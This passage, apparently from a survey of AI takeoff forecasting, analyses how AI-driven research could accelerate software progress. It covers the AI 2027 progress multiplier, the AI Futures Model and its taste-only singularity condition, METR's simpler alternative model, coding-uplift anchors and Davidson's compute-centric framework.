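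Most improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The main exception was the change from LSTMs, an older design that processes text in sequence, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. Each doubling of compute reduced the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error by about 6 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

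Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023. They also estimated the gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Guidance published in 2020 had favoured model size too heavily, a mistake that mattered more as training runs grew.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 training scale |
| --- | --- |
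| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The total is about half the nearly 7,000 reported in an earlier version of the paper. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the same innovations may have produced only about a 20-fold gain. Someone with a small, fixed budget would have seen much slower progress than the usual historical estimates suggest.

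The numbers are very uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two designs' trends by 25 per cent produces totals from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves match the measured performance of small models. The gains that depend on scale account for most of the total in every case.

Ho and colleagues earlier looked for such gains in published results and concluded that they were negligible. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this point because they separate the effect of better algorithms from that of growing compute.

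Cunningham and colleagues show why the distinction matters with two formulas. Let T be training compute and C be the capability of the resulting AI. The usual assumption is

C = A · T

so better algorithms always help, however little compute is available. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T.

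| A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The two formulas give different results only when algorithms have advanced beyond what the available compute can use. If T rose quickly enough in the past to stay ahead of A, both formulas would fit the historical record equally well. Automated research on fixed hardware would raise A without raising T. Under the alternative formula, capability would then stop rising at T², and further discoveries would not produce better AI researchers, though cheaper inference might still let the company run more of them.

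A company could postpone this limit by moving compute from experiments to training. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI could have made its final training runs in 2024 about ten times larger by giving up all its other research. It could do this only once, and would lose the experiments it needed to find better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable in small tests, so a shortage of compute makes them harder both to discover and to use.

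Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only with compute they would never have, or to specialise in small training runs that would soon be obsolete. If hardware stopped growing, researchers could look for better ways to use the training compute they had, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this kind of response to changing incentives directed technical change.

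Progress on small models suggests that this could work to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But researchers made these gains while the industry was also learning from larger and larger models. AI researchers on fixed hardware would also have to keep producing more capable models with the same compute, which is different from matching an old model with less compute.

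## The progress multiplier in AI 2027 and its meaning in a growth model

Duplicated work, scarce compute and tasks that only people can do limit how much AI speeds up software progress. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, combines these effects in a single number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), uses the multiplier to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating coding to far surpassing people at every cognitive task. The median estimate is about a year, assuming no increase in training compute.

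### What the multiplier holds fixed

The definition of the progress multiplier, M, compares two versions of a leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms and one that is not allowed to. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, M is 5. Neither may expand its compute by more than about 1 per cent, so M measures software progress alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so if compute kept growing at its usual pace, an M of 5 would speed up overall AI progress only about threefold.

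The company without AI may still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, as long as the models don't do the researchers' work. Its staff and computing power follow the trends that Kokotajlo and Lifland project for a leading company without research automation. They chose projected staff over actual staff because otherwise a company's multiplier would jump when it dismissed researchers whom AI had replaced, even though its AI had not improved.

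Both versions also start from the same technology, so M compares the pace of research with and without AI at the same date, not next year's pace with today's. The software engineer Steve Newman stresses this in *When Decades Become Days* (2025). The scenario ends with AI research running about 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI at that date. By then, the easy improvements may be gone, and people working without AI would make slow progress.

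### From human-only years to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path into four milestones.

- A superhuman coder matches the company's best engineer at coding for AI research and works 30 times as fast. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
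- A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median one.
- Artificial superintelligence surpasses the best people by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 estimates how long the company's researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, with staff and compute fixed. The table gives medians, with 80 per cent intervals in brackets.

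| Milestone | M | Human-only years to the next milestone | Simulated time to the next milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

If M stayed at 25, the 19 human-only years in the second row would take about nine months. But M rises to 250 along the way, and Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that it does so exponentially. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, M is 25 · 10^f when a fraction f of the work is complete. The time required is

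19 · ∫₀¹ df / (25 · 10^f) = (19/25) · (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

or about 3.6 months. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half 0.9. The same rule gives 0.16 years for the last gap, so it reproduces both simulated medians. If M instead rose exponentially with calendar time, the 19 years of work would take only 2.3 months.

This calculation mixes two slightly different baselines. The number of researchers is fixed in the human-only years but grows on trend in the definition of M. The mismatch is small over a few months but would matter if the process took years.

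The forecast assumes, as the scenario does, that AI reaches the first milestone in March 2027. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has since estimated that events are moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. Even with the starting date fixed, the 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The true uncertainty is wider, because the simulation varies how many years the work would take humans alone but keeps the multipliers fixed.

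Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that the second gap would require only 11.5 years of human-only research, but would take a full calendar year to cross. This implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. These are rough averages, but they suggest that the forecasters disagreed more about how much AI would speed up research than about how much research remained.

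### How Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the numbers

AI 2027 assumes that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster. Overall progress would speed up much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. AI 2027 estimates the overall speedup by multiplying guesses for five effects.

| Effect of superhuman coders | Guessed change in pace |
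| --- | --- |
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

The product is about 5.8, which AI 2027 lowers to 5. The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 rejects because it felt too high. AI 2027 acknowledges that this also casts doubt on the 5.

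For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two other methods. One starts with human researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. The median guess of six AI safety researchers was that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them to 60 per cent of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because work at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtyfold cut. (Their formula gives 26 per cent.) Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and roughly halved the result because copies lack diversity. This gave a progress multiplier of 26.

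The other method starts from the five researchers' answers that Davidson and Houlden also used. These implied a fivefold speed-up of AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for ability, as in the first method, which gave 24. They found it surprising that the two methods agreed, but both use the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Without it, both methods would give about 10.

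The higher multipliers also depend on guesses by the same eight people. Their median guess was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, instead of the median researcher's. A superintelligent researcher is defined as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. That multiplies the pace by 3.25², or about 10, which takes M from 25 to 250. Continuing at that rate to superintelligence would multiply the pace by another 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000. Both the 250 and the 2,000 extrapolate from differences among people to abilities that no person has.

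The estimates of human-only years are just as uncertain. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, might need only new training environments, or might lack skills that require a scientific advance. For the second gap, they supposed that AI reaches the level of a median researcher after 10 years' worth of human research and that of the best researcher after another 5, which increases cumulative research by 50%. The second gap is twice as large as the one between those researchers, so cumulative research must grow by 50% two more times, from 15 years to 34, which takes 19 years. If going from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the second gap would require 60 human-only years, and the step would take 11 months instead of 3.6.

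In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A disclaimer added in December 2025 warns that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this unavoidable, since there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released the same month, calculates the multiplier from research inputs instead of assigning a fixed one to each milestone.

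### The multiplier in Jones's law

To put the multiplier into Jones's law, let L be human research effort and let M multiply the pace that people would achieve alone:

growth rate of A = M · δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Compute is constant here, so δ can include its effect. Without AI, M is 1 and the equation is Jones's original law.

If M rises once and then stays constant, the effect is the same as a one-time increase in the number of researchers. Growth speeds up immediately, then gradually returns to λn/β, where n is the growth rate of human effort.

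With λ = 0.75, β = 1.5 and n = 4 per cent, as in the earlier example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. If M rises to 5, growth jumps to 10 per cent, then falls to 4.9 per cent after 10 years and 2.4 per cent after 50, approaching 2 per cent again. In the long run, technology is 5^(1/β), or about 2.9, times as advanced as it would have been without AI. If human effort were constant, growth would fall towards zero.

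Lifland told AXRP that the separate forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive made a mistake of this kind. If AI doubled the pace of research at one moment, the forecast assumed that software would keep progressing twice as fast, and did not account for later improvements being harder. He gave the example of an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold but works on software that is already close to its limit, so it makes very little progress. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it divides the years humans alone would need to close a particular gap by the multiplier for that same gap.

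If human effort is fixed and M rises by b per cent for each one per cent rise in A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(b−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if b is greater than β. The size of M doesn't matter for this condition, so growth slows if M reaches 100 and stops rising, but can accelerate when M is only 2 if M is rising quickly enough with A.

Full automation determines b. When AI labour, C·A, replaces human effort, the pace of discovery is proportional to (C·A)^λ instead of L^λ, so

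M = (C·A/L)^λ

With chips and the human baseline fixed, M is proportional to A^λ, so b equals λ. The condition becomes λ > β, which is equivalent to Eth and Davidson's threshold, r > 1. If research also needs compute for experiments, b equals λα, as in Davidson and Houlden's model.

### What the milestones imply about acceleration

We can apply this test to *AI 2027* without choosing units for A. Let S be cumulative research, measured in human-only years. With human effort fixed, A is proportional to S^(1/β) under Jones's law, so the condition b > β means M must rise by more than one per cent for each one per cent rise in S. Under full automation, M rises by r per cent for each one per cent rise in S. The growth rate of A is proportional to M/S. In the table, we apply these formulas to Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates.

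| Milestone | S | M | Rise in M per 1% rise in S, since the last milestone | Growth rate of A, relative to the first milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 11 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 15 | 25 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 34 | 250 | 2.8% | 16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 129 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 34 |

The progress multiplier M rises 400-fold, but software progress becomes only 34 times faster, because people working without AI would by then make progress at about a twelfth of their original pace. Progress accelerates throughout, though the feedback weakens at each step. The first step mixes two effects, because AI both takes over more kinds of research and gets better at them.

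Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. They attribute the gap mainly to how each side counts new capabilities. The historical estimates measure how much less compute a modern algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a modern result, which could be vastly more. They compare the old algorithm to Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess engines. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but they think this is too little.

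This is a reasonable objection to the historical estimates, but it doesn't establish that r is 4. That figure comes from assuming that 5 years of research, after an initial 10, would raise M about fivefold. If the same increase took 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3.

### Labour uplift and the multiplier

If AI lets a company's researchers get four times as much done, the labour uplift is 4. The progress multiplier, M, can be lower because labour is only one input to research. Suppose compute for experiments has equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is 1. Research effort then rises by a factor of √4, so M is 2. If the extra work also duplicates some existing work, as it would if the gain came from adding parallel AI workers, λ reduces M further. The table compares several assumptions and shows how much labour uplift an M of 5 would require.

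| Assumption | M if labour output quadruples | Labour uplift needed for M = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is the only input, λ = 1 | 4 | 5 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 1, λ = 1 | 2 | 25 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 1, λ = 0.6 | 1.5 | About 210 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5, λ = 1 | 1.6 | Impossible, since M stays below 2 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures show the same pattern. They expect coding 100 times faster to give an M of 5, and researchers 30 times faster to give an M of 7. They also assume that a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress to 40 per cent of its original pace, which implies an exponent of about 0.6 for labour, close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.5.

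Newman similarly argues in *When Decades Become Days* that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that even a fivefold gain in the productivity of all research talent would speed up progress by much less than a factor of five. He concludes that an M of 5 requires AI to automate far more than 80 per cent of AI research, or to help in some other way, such as by choosing better experiments.

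Unlike faster coding, better research taste multiplies research effort as a whole, not just labour. If AI picks experiments that are twice as valuable, each unit of compute yields twice as much. This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland can forecast multipliers in the hundreds without more compute, and why those forecasts depend on how far taste can improve beyond the best human's.

### Amdahl's law and the highest multipliers

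In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman objects that the forecast relies on many intuitive leaps, most of which depend on earlier ones, so the final result deserves much less confidence than any single step. Lifland replied that the forecasts are very flawed but still seem better to him than any earlier evidence he had used.

Newman's second objection concerns Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It implies that if 1 per cent of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can become at most 100 times faster. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and many other activities, and AI may speed up some of them very little. Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler version of this argument. They wrote that if AI chose much better experiments, progress could more than double even if running them still took half of researchers' time. Newman thinks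 their answer works for two factors that multiply each other, but not for a long list of different activities.

Amdahl's law corresponds to the strictest case of Aghion and colleagues' task model, in which σ is zero. With a σ of 0.5, the limit would rise from 100 to 10,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland in effect reply that σ is above zero, because good work on one activity can partly make up for slow work on another.

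The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer, arguing that activities that are hard to automate would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher but would not hold back research after that. The forecast defines such an AI as one that can do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast. Even if it were no better than people at the 1 per cent of the work that is hardest to automate, doing that work 30 times as fast would raise the limit on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he remained very uncertain.

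Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, rather than everyone whose work goes into a better model. With the broader definition, he thought he might increase his estimates of the time needed to reach the milestones. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only years somewhat too long, so on balance he expected somewhat slower progress than the forecast did.

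Newman still found the highest multipliers hard to accept, because a 2,000-fold speed-up leaves no room for even minor shortages of compute or data. He later illustrated what the scenario's 2,500-fold speed-up might involve. AI could choose experiments that are 10 times as informative, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the compute. He wrote that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

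A reader of Newman's follow-up defended large multipliers by imagining the reverse case, a company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 mediocre researchers who thought 100 times more slowly. The reader argued that this company would progress far more slowly than OpenAI, so much faster and better researchers should produce a similarly large speed-up. In the growth models, this symmetry holds only if σ is 1. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth reduces research effort about 50-fold, but raising it 100-fold slightly less than doubles research effort. The argument therefore works only if either compute does not become a bottleneck or better taste keeps increasing the value of each experiment.

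Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that M must level off somewhere, but they see no sign that the best human researchers are near the limit of research taste. In the scenario, M reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, though they say they put little effort into this figure because the story does not depend on it. They also point out a problem with the definition of M. AI may eventually make discoveries that people never could, however long they tried. M would then be infinite even if software were improving at a modest pace, and could no longer be used to calculate the growth rate of A, because the human pace it multiplies would be zero.

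## The AI Futures Model: calculating the multiplier from research inputs

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the progress multiplier, M, by judgement at each milestone. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that instead calculates M at every date from the labour and compute that go into research. Forecasters still guess many of the model's inputs, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

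The model covers the period from the present to superintelligence. In it, AI first becomes an automated coder, able to replace a leading company's whole coding staff, and then a superhuman researcher, able to replace the research staff too. Unlike the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, the model includes compute growth throughout.

### From coding labour to better AI

The calculation starts with coding labour, G. People and AI divide the coding tasks between them, and AI's share rises along an S-shaped curve as it improves. The model combines the tasks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, the type used earlier for tasks and for compute. Its σ is one-third, which makes the tasks strong complements. If AI did half of them using almost no compute and people moved to the other half, coding labour would rise only 2.8-fold.

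Coders working in parallel duplicate some effort, so the model takes roughly the square root of G. A second CES formula combines the result with experiment compute, K, to give the rate of experiments, X:

X = [w · K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) · G^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. The median ρ is about −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, within the range that Forethought considers most likely. Because σ is below 1, X has a ceiling if compute is fixed. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for that ceiling runs from about 2 to 200 times the starting rate. The table applies the formula to three values in this range.

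| Ceiling on X | X if coding labour rises 100-fold | X if it rises a million-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 19 |

The value of each experiment depends on research taste, Q. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. Each time effective compute doubles, AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations of the human range, and each standard deviation makes experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. A company replaces the researchers whose taste its AI surpasses, so average taste rises slowly at first and faster once AI is better than most of the staff.

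Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and Jones's law turns it into software progress:

R = Q · X

dA/dt = δ · R · A^(1−β)

The duplication parameter λ is one here because X already accounts for duplicated work. Effective compute is A multiplied by training compute. When effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding and has better taste, and the cycle repeats.

Because M compares research at the same level of software, the terms in A cancel:

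M = (Q · X) / (Q without AI · X without AI)

For example, M would be about 4.3 if AI raised coding labour 100-fold, average taste doubled and the ceiling on X were 20. With Lifland's median inputs, M was about 1.1 at the end of 2025.

### Acceleration through taste alone

Once AI does all the coding, making coding even faster adds little because experiment compute limits X. Better research taste still multiplies research effort, so the AI Futures Project asks whether progress could keep accelerating through improvements in taste alone, with compute and coding labour held fixed. It calls this a taste-only singularity.

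Suppose AI's taste improves by m per cent for each one per cent rise in effective compute. With compute fixed, effective compute rises only through A, so

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m/β is above one, which has the same form as Eth and Davidson's condition that r = λ/β is above one. In their model, the feedback comes from having more AI workers, whereas here the number of experiments stays the same and better software makes each one more informative. The AI Futures Project considers this the more natural way to measure progress because it expects better taste to drive any software intelligence explosion.

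Lifland's median values in December were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, a ratio of 0.79, so improvements in taste alone would not keep software progress accelerating. Each doubling of software would take about 5 per cent longer than the last. Taste, and with it M, doubles once for every four doublings of software, so each doubling of M would take about 20 per cent longer than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of M took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures of ability.

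That estimate has already changed. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lists values from Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead for two inputs that determine m. The first is the taste slope, which measures how fast AI climbs the human range, and the second is how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. m is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the second input. The last two columns use this relationship and keep everything else at Lifland's December medians.

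| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher relative to median | m/β | Length of each doubling of M, relative to the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 0.89 |

The medians of three colleagues using the same equations therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. All three are close enough to it that modest new evidence about taste could move any of them across.

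Lifland and Halstead drew on preliminary results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which put Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, level with human experts in research taste. Under Kokotajlo's December settings, AI would not have matched the median researcher at an AI company until around May 2030. But P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, and AI may do worse at choosing research directions whose value takes months to become clear. Tests against people also cannot show whether the pattern continues beyond the human range. The formula implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be about 45 times as good at choosing experiments, before allowing for limits to taste.

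### How long takeoff takes

The forecasters ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. With Lifland's December ranges, 38 per cent of runs had a taste-only singularity, and in 17 per cent the doubling time of M shrank at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. The table shows the share of runs in which AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a given time, and the probabilities Lifland gave after considering what the model leaves out.

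| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Share of runs | Lifland's overall view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the second figure mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy. He also thought that companies with abundant AI labour might turn to research that needs less compute. Because compute grows, a run can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, so these figures are not probabilities of a software intelligence explosion.

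In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when automation comes early. Among runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent had doublings of M that shortened faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo is unsure that this relationship is right, because companies would have far more compute if automation came late, and takeoff might then be extremely fast.

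The August update lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the AI researchers immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model first, and the AI Futures Project now simulates that training. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other unavoidable delays, and gives a 25 per cent chance that they would stretch even the fastest takeoffs to at least six months.

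### Why the date of automated coding moved

The equations start from the effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder. In December the forecasters estimated this by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length they thought an automated coder would need. With median inputs, the new model predicted the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* for December 2031, about five years later than the older time-horizon model's date of January 2027. The AI Futures Project divides this delay roughly as follows.

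| Change to the model | Added delay |
| --- | --- |
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments | 1 year |

The two-year item includes a bug in the old code and the mistake Lifland described to AXRP, which was ignoring that later software improvements are harder to find. The corrections changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that his date had moved only from 2027 to 2029. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and mistakes he had not found.

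### The objection to time horizons

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that the model has 33 parameters and that its results depend too heavily on one of them. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because it is unclear what a very long time horizon means.

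The AI Futures Project argues for modeling each doubling of AI's time horizon as easier than the last. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which steady exponential growth would never achieve. But this doesn't show when growth will become faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, assuming steady exponential growth delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of a month or a hundred years.

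Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons. If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, research effort is

R = (L/(1 − f))^α · K^ζ

and software follows Jones's law. People remain the bottleneck on every task AI can't do, and f approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. The median run reaches 99 per cent automation in late 2032, and most runs have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's main results survive simplification fairly well.

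That reassurance applies much more to the date of automation than to acceleration. Kwa leaves out superhuman taste, and progress in his model always slows when inputs are fixed. He attributes the slowdown to the model's form, but it also depends on his parameter ranges. At high levels of automation, each one per cent rise in effective compute shrinks the human share of tasks by v per cent. Progress would then accelerate if αv exceeded β, which is Tadepalli's capability condition with σ equal to zero. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, but the same equations could produce an explosion with different ranges.

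### Coding uplift as an anchor

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* argued that a reliable record of how much AI speeds up coding would be significantly better to extrapolate than METR's time horizon trend. In August the AI Futures Project added this measure, a type of labour uplift it calls coding uplift, and gave it more weight than time horizons.

The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with each estimate.

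| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift of an automated coder | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The date is much less sensitive to the definition of an automated coder than it was with time horizons. The weak point is now the measurement of uplift. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually capable model in the second survey raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from comparing different things.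 Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its method underestimated the uplift. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold with every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update trusted this method least, because wider adoption and generous financing can raise revenue without AI improving.

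Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift inputs.

Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than those in April. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60 per cent because the model seemed overconfident. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so some of the apparent change between forecasts may reflect different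 assumptions.

The new anchors address much of Kwa's objection about dates, but the takeoff results still depend on m and β. The AI Futures Project concedes that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. It argues that a model makes those guesses explicit, and its website lets readers substitute their own. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks that disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more for now than better estimates of the model's inputs.

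## Adding chips and the wider economy: Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek

The AI Futures Model lets computing power grow, but it leaves out AI's effect on that growth. AI can help engineers design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. An acceleration that relied on these effects could sustain itself, because the extra computing power would come from AI. But it would not be a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on fixed hardware.

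### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the first full attempt to model these effects together in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI programmed the model and ran its simulations. Readers can enter their own inputs on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

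Davidson started from an earlier forecasting method with three inputs: the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training runs. That method assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. Davidson instead applied Jones's law to both and had research spending rise as AI becomes more valuable. In his model, AI also takes over tasks gradually, including tasks in software and hardware research.

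How quickly this happens depends on the gap between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that crossing the gap takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

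His median estimate for the period was about three years, assuming AI reaches the upper milestone by 2100. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the period would last less than a year and a 20 per cent chance that it would last more than ten. In the simulations, AI's help with research shortened the period by a factor of about 2.5.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They were based on the assumption that training AI to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering this to 10^31 raised the chance of crossing the gap within a year from 25 to about 40 per cent, so the predicted speed depended strongly on a guess about the training requirement. Davidson's method has lasted better, and later models still use his gap to describe gradual automation.

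### When two weak loops make a strong one

It isn't obvious from a large simulation which assumptions cause acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for acceleration. They model a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips.

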